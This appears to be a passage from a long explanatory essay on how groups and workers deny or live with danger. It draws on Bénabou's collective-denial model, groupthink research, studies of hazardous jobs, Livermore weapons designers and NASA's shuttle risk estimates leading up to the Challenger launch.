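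So the same ten people with the same report can settle into either denial or realism, and no one person has a reason to break the habit. After bad news, denial leaves each member much worse off, with a total of −7.5, counting her hopes as well as the outcome, compared with 0 on the realistic team. Both habits can last as long as s is between about 0.195 and 0.25. People with weaker feelings about the future would always face the facts, and people with stronger feelings would always deny them.

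To isolate this mechanism, Bénabou kept the model simple: nobody in it can persuade a colleague, halt the whole project or resign. But people often make real safety decisions jointly, such as whether to start up a plant, and one stubborn engineer can sometimes block them. Saucet (2014), in *Wishful thinking*, adapted the idea to a team that makes a single decision together. There too, a person has more incentive to deny bad news among deniers than she would alone, and less among realists. Saucet designed a laboratory experiment to test this but had not yet run it.

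### What makes denial contagious

In Bénabou's model, denial spreads only if it hurts other people. When θL is positive, a colleague who ignores bad news and keeps working does everyone some good, as an overconfident player may do for a sports team. Bénabou's business example is a bank whose staff keep making ordinary mortgages in a mild recession. This optimism makes the bad news less bad for others, so they find it easier to accept and are less likely to deny it. When θL is negative, a colleague's optimism makes the bad news worse for others, so they find it harder to accept and are more likely to deny it too. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

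The effect grows as people's fates become more closely tied. In the example, raising α from 0.2 to 0.3 makes each engineer depend less on the others, and only realism can last. Lowering it to 0.15 leaves only denial. Bénabou therefore expects the most denial in close groups that are hard to leave, whose members have skills they can't use elsewhere or have staked their pensions or reputations on the project. He also expects it among people working on new and complex technologies that usually pay off but could end in disaster. The engineer can't make her nine colleagues stop, so his account resembles Witte's theory that frightened people turn to denial when they feel helpless.

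His examples are less convincing than his algebra. Enron's employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in the company's stock, and most never sold, although they could have at almost any time. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30% of its stock until the last day. Both groups evidently believed in their employers, but they were free to sell, so they are poor examples of people with no way out. Loyalty or inertia might explain why they kept their stock just as well as dread does.

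A worse disaster can either end a group's denial or cause it. If θL falls from −8 to −14 in the example, a team in denial becomes realistic, because the damage each engineer does to herself now outweighs the extra relief. Where people depend on one another still more, Bénabou finds that worse news can drive a realistic group into denial. That would be worrying for any technology whose worst case is catastrophic.

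However, this part of the theory has a serious problem. Denial can spread this way only if people deny more when they have more to dread, and Engelmann's volunteers hardly did so when the stakes rose. If engineers are like those volunteers, a colleague's denial would frighten them without making them much more likely to deny the danger themselves. People who have months to explain a report away may behave differently, though.

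Bénabou also derived a version in which nobody distorts news but people can choose not to look at it. They dislike finding out early about a risky future. When colleagues who stay ignorant add to the risk a person bears, she becomes less willing to look as well. At the plant, engineers would put off a test because they know others will press ahead whatever the result.

### From leaders to subordinates

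In a hierarchy, people are affected most by the denial of whoever can hurt them most. Workers may lose their jobs if a manager ignores bad news and invests in a doomed product, while the manager loses little if the workers put more effort into the product than it deserves. When this difference is large enough, the manager's attitude depends only on her own costs and feelings, and the workers adopt the same attitude, whether realism or denial. They influence her only when she and they are already denying some of the bad news and facing the rest.

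The workers in this account come to believe what their boss believes, rather than just flattering her, because otherwise they would have to live with the knowledge that she is leading them into trouble. A rule that lets them speak freely would therefore achieve little by itself, because they would have no doubts to report.

Rank matters here only because people of higher rank usually have more power to do harm. At a chemical plant, a junior inspector who approves a faulty valve could kill the director. A director who works on the site should therefore be more sensitive to how the inspector deals with bad news than one in a distant head office.

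Bénabou points to several organizations that seem to fit his account, including NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. He acknowledges that nobody had formally studied this kind of motivated thinking across a whole firm or market. Investigators pick such cases because they ended badly, so the cases can't show how often equally hopeful leaders had staff who stayed realistic, or how often the hopeful leaders were right.

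### Why a group might protect its critics

A critic who brings up bad news late in a project is likely to be unwelcome, because she can't save the engineers the work they have already done and only takes away their hope. If the engineers expect to silence her, they can deny the news more confidently in the first place.

If feelings are strong enough, the whole team may prefer not to hear the truth even while there is time to stop. If s rises to 1.5 and the other numbers above stay the same, each member of a team in denial has a total of +0.7 after bad news, because the pleasure of hoping slightly outweighs the damage to come. Members of a realistic team still get 0, so anyone who insisted on the truth would make all her colleagues worse off.

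But the habit of denial also makes good news less believable, because engineers who know that their team calls every report good can't be sure when one really is. When the news is good, each of them ends up with 18.8, compared with 24.2 for engineers on a realistic team. The news is good four times in five, and averaged over good and bad news, the habit leaves each person about 4.2 worse off. Before the report arrives, all ten engineers would agree to a rule that protects critics, but after a bad report they would all want to repeal it.

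Bénabou uses this to explain why organizations and societies commit in advance to whistleblower protections, appointed devil's advocates and guarantees of free speech. These protections have to be hard to remove, because people will most want to remove them when they need them. They also discourage denial from the start, since there is less point in suppressing a report that somebody will bring up again.

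This argument assumes that people know their own habits. Engineers who never noticed that they forget bad news would trust every good report completely, and with s at 1.5 they would come out ahead on average by staying in denial. This is a real weakness, because Boyle and colleagues found that people's sense of whether they were biased doesn't track how biased they were. But the calculation covers only the engineers. People who live near the plant bear some of the damage without sharing the pleasure of the team's hopes, so they would want the critic protected in any case.

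### Groupthink, herding and pressure to conform

Bénabou took his title from a theory by the psychologist Irving Janis, whose 1971 article *Groupthink* tried to explain disasters such as the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. Janis argued that in a close, friendly group, the wish to agree can keep members from looking realistically at the alternatives. Members hold back their doubts and come to think that everyone else is certain. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the leader.

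Janis thought reassurance was part of the attraction. Open disagreement makes people anxious that they are about to commit a serious error, so they avoid it without quite realizing it. He also described an illusion of invulnerability, which comforts people about obvious dangers. Shortly before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the fleet there, heard from his intelligence chief that the Navy had lost radio contact with Japan's aircraft carriers. Kimmel joked that they might be rounding Diamond Head, the headland at Honolulu, when they were in fact on their way to attack his fleet.

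Janis attributes groupthink to friendship and loyalty, and considers the danger greatest when a tight-knit group is under stress. In Bénabou's model, denial can spread even among engineers who dislike one another and never meet, as long as they share the consequences and know that the others are in denial. Making a team less friendly might therefore reduce the groupthink Janis describes but would do nothing about the kind Bénabou describes. Reducing each person's stake in the project should help with the latter.

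Experiments have given Janis little support. *Groupthink – a monument to truthiness?* (Aldag, 2022) describes a 2000 study in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions on people role-playing a group decision. Two predictions held up, and seven results were significantly the reverse of what Janis expected. Other researchers found that members of cohesive groups censored themselves less and disagreed more. Aldag has criticized groupthink since the 1990s, and Park himself concluded only that Janis was partly right. Still, two out of 23 is a poor result for a theory that people routinely cite after disasters. These findings don't count against Bénabou's model, which makes none of these claims about friendship, but that model hasn't passed a comparable test either.

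Herding also differs from shared denial. In the standard economic account, each person has some private information and sees what others do. If enough others have already pressed ahead, a person may sensibly conclude that they know something and ignore her own doubts. She wants the truth throughout and follows the crowd only when it is more likely than she is to be right. Bénabou's model rules this out by giving everyone the same report, so nobody can learn anything from a colleague's choice. Publishing everyone's test results should stop a herd, but it would not stop people who have already seen the results and explained them away.

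Wishful thinking can also spread when others mistake it for knowledge. In market experiments, *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* (Seybert, 2009) found that people bet too heavily on outcomes they wanted, and that other traders took those bets as a sign of good information. Trading then made everyone's beliefs more wishful instead of correcting them. An engineer might similarly take a colleague's confidence as evidence that the colleague has checked a valve.

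The simplest alternative explanation is pressure to conform, where people see the danger but keep quiet because they fear the boss. Bénabou gives two reasons to doubt that this explains enough. First, leaders have ignored warnings that reached them in private, such as the memo an Enron vice president sent to the chief executive. Second, if people were only pretending to agree, they should act on their real beliefs when nobody at work is watching.

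### What the managers did with their own houses

Cheng and colleagues traced house purchases by securitization managers, which show how the managers behaved when nobody at work was watching. The sample had 400 managers, mostly from the registration list of a 2006 industry conference in Las Vegas, along with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practice real-estate law.

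In 2005 the managers who owned homes bought second homes or traded up to more expensive ones at a rate of about 12 purchases per 100 people, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and for already owning several homes, only the gap with the analysts was statistically clear. The managers also did not leave the market early. In 2006 they sold homes without replacing them at a rate of 3 per 100 people, compared with 4 for the analysts and 2 for the lawyers. From 2000 to 2010 their housing portfolios returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts'.

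The managers were particularly bold in Southern California, where the bubble was much larger than in New York. They also seem to have expected their bonuses to last. Their incomes rose sharply during the boom, and the prices of the homes they bought rose by about the same proportion.

This makes it unlikely that the managers were just going along with their bosses, but it is weaker evidence that they picked up their optimism from one another. Bénabou would expect the most denial among people with the most to lose from a crash, and some of the results fit. Managers who sold mortgage securities did worse with their houses than those who bought them, and managers at the firms whose shares later fell furthest did worse than those at firms that held up. But the riskiest firms may have attracted people who were already optimistic. Some managers may also have had to sell at a bad time, since the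 extra home sales in 2007 and 2008 came mainly from people who had lost their jobs.

Another comparison casts some doubt on the idea that denial spread from the top. At 19 firms with both managers and analysts in the sample, the managers still bought more second and larger homes in 2002–2003 and 2006–2007, though the difference in 2004–2005 was small and could be due to chance. Reckless chief executives put the analysts' jobs at risk too, so denial spreading from the top should have reached both groups. The extra optimism seems to have been a feature of the mortgage business more than of whole firms.

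The best sign of denial in the industry comes from other research by Foote and two colleagues, which Bénabou cites. Analysts at the banks had estimated fairly accurately how much their mortgage securities would lose if house prices fell, but they gave a fall a very low probability, even after prices had started to drop across the country. People explaining away a warning would make this mistake, but so would people who had honestly learned the wrong lesson from years of rising prices.

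None of this research measured fear. To distinguish a manager who had talked herself out of her worries from one who had never had any, researchers would need evidence from inside the workplace about which warnings people received and how they felt about them.

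## How do people who work with danger live with their fear?

Someone with a dangerous job can come to believe that the danger is small, or can keep her mind off it while still believing it is large. Only the first is self-reassurance, because it changes what she believes about the risk, but either could lead her to leave her safety harness in the truck. Researchers who have studied people in their workplaces have found far more evidence of the second.

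### Taking the job, then believing in it

In *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), George Akerlof and William Dickens modeled how workers in dangerous jobs come to believe that the work is safe. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, such as "I am a sensible person" and "I took a job that could maim me". A worker can relieve it by quitting or by deciding that the job is safe.

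The model has two periods. In the first, a worker takes a hazardous job for the higher pay, before any protective equipment exists. In the second, equipment comes on sale and she decides whether to buy it. She has some control over what she believes about the danger, but once she chooses a belief, she keeps it. If she believes the job is safe, she avoids fear in the first period but has no reason to buy the equipment in the second.

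A simplified example shows why she might accept that trade. Suppose she has a 1% chance of an accident in the second period that would cost her $100,000, an expected loss of $1,000. A guard that prevents the accident costs $600, so she will buy it only if she puts the chance at 0.6% or higher. Holding that belief means living through the first period with at least 60% of the fear that the full truth would cause. If she would pay $1,000 to be rid of the full fear, staying worried enough to buy the guard leaves her worse off by $1,200, counting $600 for the fear and $600 for the guard. Believing that the job is safe leaves her worse off by only the expected $1,000 in injuries. She therefore chooses to believe it is safe, and later turns down the guard even though it costs less than the injuries she should expect without it.

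Oddly, as Econlib describes it, fully rational agents deliberately choose to be irrational. This also gives an unusual argument for safety laws. If the law required the guard, the worker could stop worrying in the first period and still have protection in the second, for $600 in all. Telling her the facts would achieve less, because she knew them at the start and chose to stop believing them.

Akerlof and Dickens's argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that beliefs last. A worker who could reconsider the danger when the safety guard went on sale would buy it. They supported their assumptions mainly with psychology experiments in which people changed their opinions to fit what they had already done. In one study they cite, people who had just bet on a horse were more confident in it than people still waiting in line to bet. This is good evidence that commitment itself raises confidence,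 since the two groups were the same sort of people a minute or so apart. But the bettors were not afraid of being hurt. Akerlof and Dickens also mention a more relevant case, reports that workers who handled benzene, a cause of leukemia, denied that their chemicals were dangerous. Nobody had recorded what those workers believed before they took the job, so they may never have known about the danger.

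### What workers know about their risks

For *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (1984), W. Kip Viscusi and Charles O'Connor asked 335 chemical workers to mark the risk of their jobs on a scale, then showed each of them a warning label for a substance that would supposedly replace the chemicals they worked with. On average, the workers first estimated their yearly risk of injury at about 10%. Those who read a label for an ingredient of tear gas raised their estimate to about 18%, compared with about 26% for asbestos and about 31% for TNT. A label for baking soda lowered the estimate. Many of the workers who had read about a dangerous substance also said they would want more pay or would think about quitting.

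These workers did not explain the warnings away. But the result is weaker evidence against Akerlof and Dickens's model than it looks, because the chemical was imaginary and the workers had not yet agreed to handle it. In the model, people see a danger clearly before they commit. A better test would have given workers alarming news about a substance they had already used for ten years.

Evidence from real jobs mostly supports Viscusi and O'Connor. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a survey of 496 workers in which the share who called their job dangerous rose with their industry's injury rate, starting from 24% in the safest industries. In *Worker Responses to Occupational Risk of Cancer*, Robinson built an index of cancer risk from toxicology data and found that it correlated strongly with workers' reports of health hazards. Exposed workers were also more likely to quit than similar workers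 elsewhere. In Viscusi's 1979 learning model, explained in *Hazard Pay in Unsafe Jobs*, people often know little about the hazards when they start, learn from experience, and leave if the job is worse than they thought. Akerlof and Dickens describe the opposite process, in which workers know the hazards at the start and then forget them.

Wages also suggest that workers recognize the risk of death. Viscusi estimated for the Cato Institute that American firms pay between $3 million and $6 million in extra wages for each expected workplace death, which they would hardly need to do if their workers thought themselves safe. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) describes the evidence of extra pay for the risk of nonfatal injury as mixed.

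None of this rules out optimism bias. Loggers can know that logging is more dangerous than sewing and still underestimate the danger by half. And when alarmed workers quit, the ones who remain look calmer as a group.

Studies that compare particular tasks find that workers do misjudge risk in systematic ways. Seabury and colleagues describe two such studies by Zimolong. In one, construction workers underestimated the risks of their routine tasks and overestimated those of tasks they rarely did or didn't fully understand. In the other, railway shunters, who couple and uncouple train cars, underestimated the risks of routine work and overestimated those of tasks with a reputation for danger. Rundmo surveyed 915 workers on Norwegian oil platforms and found that they associated risk more with disasters and major accidents than with their everyday jobs.

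The shunters overestimated the danger of the most frightening tasks. If fear were lowering their estimates, it should have lowered those the most. Familiarity explains the pattern better, so these mistakes are much closer to Vaughan's normalization of deviance than to self-reassurance.

Surveys, including one that Mika Kivimäki and Raija Kalimo published in 1993, have generally found that nuclear plant staff see less danger in nuclear power than the public does. The staff's lower estimate may be accurate rather than a sign of denial, since they know things about reactors that the public doesn't. Lennart Sjöberg and Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg found in *Knowledge and Risk Perception Among Nuclear Power Plant Employees* (1991) that employees who knew less about radiation tended to think it was riskier.

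That favors knowledge as the explanation for the gap, but not decisively. People who are comfortable with nuclear power are more likely to apply for the jobs, and someone who wants to feel safe may study the reassuring facts most closely. It would be better evidence of denial if staff beside the reactor gave lower risk estimates than equally knowledgeable staff in a distant office. Without such a comparison, knowledge and selection seem enough to explain the gap.

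### Keeping fear out of sight

The French psychiatrist Christophe Dejours studied men who had good reason to be afraid but acted as if they weren't. In *Madness and work* (2015), he reports that workers on building sites resisted safety rules, showed off their strength, and held contests of skill and courage that added new dangers. They tested newcomers in the same way. They mocked the manhood of any man who complained, hesitated or took too much interest in safety, and such men often left.

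Dejours thinks that these men were tormented by fear and could not have kept working if they had felt it fully. He calls their habits a collective defense strategy. Inventing risks of their own made them feel that they controlled the danger. Putting on safety equipment reminded them of what they were trying to forget. A frightened colleague reminded them too, so the group drove him out. This punishment of anyone who mentions the danger differs from Bénabou's account, in which engineers deny a danger because their colleagues' recklessness makes it worse.

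On the whole, Dejours suggests that the builders did not judge the danger to be smaller, and he calls their apparent ignorance of it a façade. He comes closest to describing a changed belief in *A loucura do trabalho* (1992), the Portuguese edition of a book first published in France in 1980. When a man died after a reckless stunt, the others would say that he had been asking for it. Dejours allows that this may have been true, but it also let them think that anyone who wasn't asking for it would be all right. That belief is about who gets hurt, so a man could hold it and still know how many builders die.

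Workers at petrochemical plants played ball games through the night, held banquets, turned a compressor filter into a pizza grill and cooked chops in a second with steam at 800°C. They sprayed one another with fire extinguishers and spread false rumors about new protective clothing. Some of these games ended in serious injury. Dejours noticed how often the workers made fun of safety itself, and he interpreted the games as another attempt to master fear.

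If so, the attempt didn't succeed very well. Most of the workers took medicine to sleep and to get through the day. A man would wake at night unable to remember whether he had closed a valve, and stay anxious until he was back at his post. According to Dejours, management deliberately kept the workers afraid, because frightened workers watched the process closely and rushed to deal with any leak, even when it wasn't their job. Here fear made people more attentive to warnings, as it seems to have done for Garrett and Sharot's firefighters.

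Much of the fear came from ignorance. Operators ran the plant using tricks picked up from one another, the engineers understood even less about its daily running, and accidents kept happening that nobody had foreseen. New workers were the most afraid, but learning several posts often made workers more anxious, because they discovered that their colleagues were guessing too. So knowledge can raise or lower fear, depending on what there is to know. This makes the calm of nuclear staff a little more reassuring than it would be if learning about a plant always made people feel better.

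Dejours describes one old plant where the fear had faded. Families had worked there for generations, the buildings and the main product had not changed in decades, and the men compared the boilers to cooking pots. Dejours thought the plant was still as deadly as a mine. Of all his cases, this one looks most like a lowered estimate of risk, and he attributes it to habit.

Dejours's method makes firmer conclusions difficult. He interpreted what workers said and avoided saying in group discussions, and deliberately set aside questionnaires and statistics, so he has no figures for how dangerous the workers thought their jobs were. His theory also risks being circular. If a worker who seems fearless is taken to be defending himself against fear, no worker could ever count as evidence against the theory. Some builders may simply enjoy showing off. Others may have dismissed the rules for a reason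 Dejours himself reports, that they knew harnesses would not prevent every accident. Brun (1995), in *Work Activity and Subjectivity*, also describes defensive strategies among power linemen, so the idea doesn't rest only on Dejours's fieldwork, but a second study in the same tradition doesn't remove the problem.

If Dejours is even partly right, fear can lead to a risky decision without distorting a person's estimate of the risk. A builder can be afraid, know exactly how dangerous the scaffold is, and still leave his harness off because wearing it makes him think about falling. Asking him to estimate the probability of a fall would reveal no bias.

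### Procedures that protected nurses

Fear of harming someone else can shape a workplace too. Around 1960 the psychoanalyst Isabel Menzies Lyth studied a London teaching hospital whose matron had asked for help in assigning student nurses to wards. She found much worry and guilt among the nurses, many minor illnesses, and a high dropout rate among the students. In *Nurses Under Stress* (1961), her summary for a nursing magazine, she argued that the hospital had gradually organized its work to shield nurses from these feelings, without anyone deciding to do so.

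Eight to ten students typically shared about thirty patients, and each did a few tasks for many of them, which kept nurses from becoming close to any one patient. Nurses referred to patients by bed number or illness, although their seniors taught them not to. Exact instructions left the students few decisions, and others checked and rechecked the ones that remained, even trivial ones. Responsibility was so vague that it was often hard to find out who should have done a task, and nurses tended to pass difficult matters up to their superiors. Smith (2014), in *Work from the 1950s that can help us reform healthcare today*, quotes her view that all this helped a nurse "avoid the conscious experience of anxiety, guilt, doubt, and uncertainty".

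The work suffered. Decisions were slow, wards could not easily adjust to a change in workload, and nurses were sometimes idle and felt guilty about it. The hospital kept its old system of assigning students long after it had become a source of stress. The defenses also brought little peace of mind. Students who seldom made decisions never gained confidence in their judgment, so they dreaded the decisions they couldn't avoid. Some of the better students gave up their training.

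Menzies Lyth never asked the nurses how likely a patient was to come to harm, and nothing in her account suggests that they thought it unlikely. If anything, they were too cautious, checking things that did not need checking. Her evidence that anxiety produced the double-checking and task lists is also indirect. Hospitals double-check drugs because errors can kill people, and a task list is a simple way to run a ward staffed by trainees. She knew that other organizations were inefficient in similar ways, and she had no calmer hospital to compare with this one. She gives a good description of a system in which everyone follows the rules and nobody is clearly responsible for the result, which would be dangerous whatever had caused it.

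### Weapons designers and the end of testing

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist and former antinuclear activist, moved to Livermore, California, in 1987 to study the people who designed nuclear weapons there. He had feared for years that he would die in a nuclear war. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that he found the designers did not fear the weapons they made. Some had marched against the Vietnam War, and three-quarters were active Christians.

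Gusterson's explanation, in his book *Nuclear Rites*, centers on nuclear tests. A test was a huge technical challenge, and designers earned standing in the laboratory by taking part in one. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), he thought each successful test strengthened their shared assumption that people who knew what they were doing could control these weapons. This feeling of mastery then carried over to deterrence, the policy of preventing war by threatening to retaliate, and many designers believed their bombs would never be used.

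Designers could make a comforting error if they drew conclusions about world politics from their tests. A successful test is evidence that they understand a bomb, but it is no evidence of what a frightened president would do in a crisis. Still, belief in deterrence was common among people who had never seen a test, and designers who believed in it may have done so before they were hired.

Other features of life at the laboratory kept people from dwelling on doubts. Staff could not discuss their work at home, and one woman learned what her husband's project was only by sitting in on his interview with Gusterson. Security checks made people wary of going to peace activists' meetings. Dark humor was common. Most of the scientists mentioned what their bombs could do to human beings only in passing, and talked about bodies in the technical language of blast waves and glass fragments. Like the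 builders' silence about accidents, this shows what people paid attention to, but not how likely they would have said a nuclear war was if asked.

Gusterson also compared three scientists who had watched bombs explode above ground. One called the result interesting and spectacular. The second felt a heaviness that left him with lasting misgivings. The third crouched in terror, wet himself and eventually stopped working on nuclear weapons. Three cases are too few to prove much, but a study of only current weapons designers would have missed the third man.

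The end of nuclear testing came close to a natural experiment. During the 1980s Livermore insisted that it could not be sure aging weapons would work without more tests. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer, was the only person there who publicly disagreed. The United States stopped testing in 1992, at first under a temporary moratorium. Gusterson recalls in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test* that the laboratory directors met with the energy secretary in May 1993 and failed to persuade her that they needed more tests. One of them then offered to keep the weapons reliable without testing if the laboratories kept the same resources. The resulting program of simulations and smaller experiments began at $4.5 billion a year and later grew to more than $8 billion.

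If bomb tests had kept the designers calm, losing the tests should have made them anxious. They were anxious, but Gusterson told MIT News that they most feared that their community would disappear. Older scientists still thought that a bomb had to be exploded to be tested, while younger ones had more faith in simulation. Within a decade the laboratory had reversed its position and built a consensus among its staff around the new one.

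Money explains this shift from doubt to confidence at least as well as fear does. Before the ban, doubt about untested weapons protected the laboratory's budget, and afterwards confidence in them did. The staff may also have had better grounds for confidence, since the new machines improved their understanding of the physics. And the belief that changed was about whether the weapons would work, not how dangerous they were, so even a clear case of wishful thinking here would not show that designers underestimated the danger of what they built.

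When Gusterson last visited, designers told him that they had great confidence in the weapons, partly because experiments and computer models supported the same conclusion and partly because the designers agreed with one another. A retired colleague had once warned him that an inexperienced designer with a computer code is like a drunk driver, wrongly sure of his own judgment. A missed forecast about the laboratory's giant laser lends some support to that warning. The laser's former director had predicted that a fusion experiment would release more energy than the laser put in by late 2012, but this first happened in December 2022. The designers' confidence in the bombs could not be checked against a result in this way without a full test.

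## Why did NASA's estimates of shuttle risk differ a thousandfold?

Every space shuttle flight tested NASA's confidence in the vehicle, whereas Livermore's designers had no full test of theirs. On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

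Feynman compared these figures with a range safety officer's record of solid-fuel rockets, which showed 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring it below 1 in 100. By that standard the engineers were somewhat optimistic too, because each shuttle had two such rockets as boosters, and even a risk of 1 in 100 for each would mean about 1 in 50 for the pair, before counting anything else that could go wrong.

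The shuttle eventually flew 135 times, and NASA lost two orbiters, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. That is about one loss every 68 flights. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been roughly one in a million.

The early flights were more dangerous than either group believed. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk of past missions. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives Hamlin's results as 1 in 12 for the first flight and then 1 in 10. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, a newspaper summary posted by Pearlman (2011), gives 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. At 1 in 10, NASA had about an 8% chance of getting through the 24 flights before Challenger's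 last without losing a shuttle.

The shuttle program's manager said in 2011 that no one could have known the real risk at the time, and he was partly right. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the risk just before the Challenger accident was about five times what a detailed analysis would then have found, mainly because the analysis would have missed dangers that the two accidents later revealed. Such an analysis would therefore have found a risk of about 1 in 50. Honest ignorance can explain an estimate of 1 in 50 when the risk was 1 in 10, but not an estimate of 1 in 100,000.

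### Where the managers' number came from

NASA needed an estimate of shuttle risk because it planned to launch Galileo, a space probe carrying plutonium, on a shuttle. According to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones, 2021), the first study found that boosters like the shuttle's had failed in about 1 launch in 40. NASA then "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that the analysts had gathered failure data and then disregarded it, apparently on the sponsor's instructions. NASA's Johnson Space Center did its own analysis and put the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

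Feynman quoted the argument in NASA's safety analysis that, because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." He asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. A retired NASA official quoted by Jones thought that some of his colleagues had begun "to confuse desire with reality" and had set the risk at whatever level seemed acceptable.

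NASA management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 would be wishful thinking if managers believed it. Feynman suggested that they may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, or may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. He didn't choose between these explanations. NASA doesn't seem to have been settled on the figure, since its director of shuttle operations later told the Los Angeles Times, in *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, that the estimate before Challenger had been 1 in 10,000.

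Jones traces NASA's dislike of such calculations to the Apollo Moon program, when an analysis put the chance of success below 5%. NASA's administrator felt the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. This was a refusal to look at bad news, but Jones says the aim was to avoid alarming the public, so the administrator may have feared more for the program than for the astronauts. Apollo's success then gave NASA staff an honest reason to think such calculations were too pessimistic.

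Engineers also disagreed with one another. For the shuttle's main engines, NASA managers again put the risk of failure at 1 in 100,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put it at 1 in 300. But engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000, while an independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman based his own guess on test records, which showed about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. Allowing for one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, enough for one engine to fly 500 missions, he put the risk at 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Rocketdyne's engineers may have been more optimistic than the other engineers because they knew the engine best, or because they most wanted to believe in it.

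### A safety factor of three

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings in each joint kept hot gas from escaping, and putty was supposed to keep the gas from reaching the rings. But after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring. They found more damage after later flights.

Before Challenger's last launch, officials considered an earlier flight on which an O-ring had eroded to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only after being cut a full radius deep. Officials divided the second depth by the first and concluded that they had "a safety factor of three."

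Feynman explained the mistake by comparing the joint to a bridge. Engineers may build a bridge to carry three times the expected load, in case of extra weight or weak steel. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the remaining two-thirds is not a safety margin. The beam was not meant to crack, so the engineers have misunderstood something and can't know where the next crack will stop. Similarly, the designers had expected no erosion, so any erosion meant that the joint was not working as they thought.

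NASA's formula for erosion came from fitting a curve to data, with erosion rising as heat to the power 0.58. Some measurements were twice as high as the curve, and others were half as high. So where the formula predicted erosion of a third of a radius, two-thirds would have been unsurprising, which cuts the supposed safety factor of three to 1.5. Feynman listed other uncertainties too, such as the strength of the gas jet. A ring could also fail without eroding through, if gas blew past before the ring sealed.

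The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *An Accident Rooted in History* describes a calculation with an even thinner margin. In 1984 Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, calculated that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory ring had still sealed after losing 0.095 inches, so NASA kept flying. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, explained that the calculation assumed the ring had sealed, and this one never had. That was true, but it also meant that the calculated maximum didn't apply if a ring failed to seal.

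NASA and Thiokol blamed a preflight leak check, in which putty could hide a bad ring, and raised the air pressure of the check. They knew that higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. The share of flights with damage or blow-by in a nozzle joint had risen from 12% to 56% after an earlier pressure increase, and it rose to 88% after this one.

### The night before the launch

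On the evening of January 27, Thiokol's engineers warned NASA by telephone that the next morning would be too cold to launch. The forecast was 26°F, and the coldest joint on any earlier shuttle flight had been at 53°F. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and the engineer Roger Boisjoly compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The seal had to form within a fraction of a second. In a bench test at 75°F, the rubber had lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds as the gap widened. At 50°F, it hadn't regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

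Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reproduces testimony about the response. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation, but said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that NASA might have to wait until April.

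When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't. Somebody pointed out that gas had also blown past the rings on a flight at 75°F, and he replied that the 53°F flight had shown much more of it. A full list of flights would have supported him better than a comparison of two. The Commission's table shows that hot gas had damaged or heated a ring in a field joint, the type that failed on Challenger, on all four flights with joints below 65°F but on only three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven affected is about 1 in 250. Without the last cold flight, launched two weeks before Challenger, the chance is still only about 1 in 77. The people who failed to make this comparison were trying to stop the launch, so a wish to feel safe can hardly explain their error.

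Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then recommended launching.

Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that a booster was ready, but that evening the roles had switched, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." He did not notice the change until days later.

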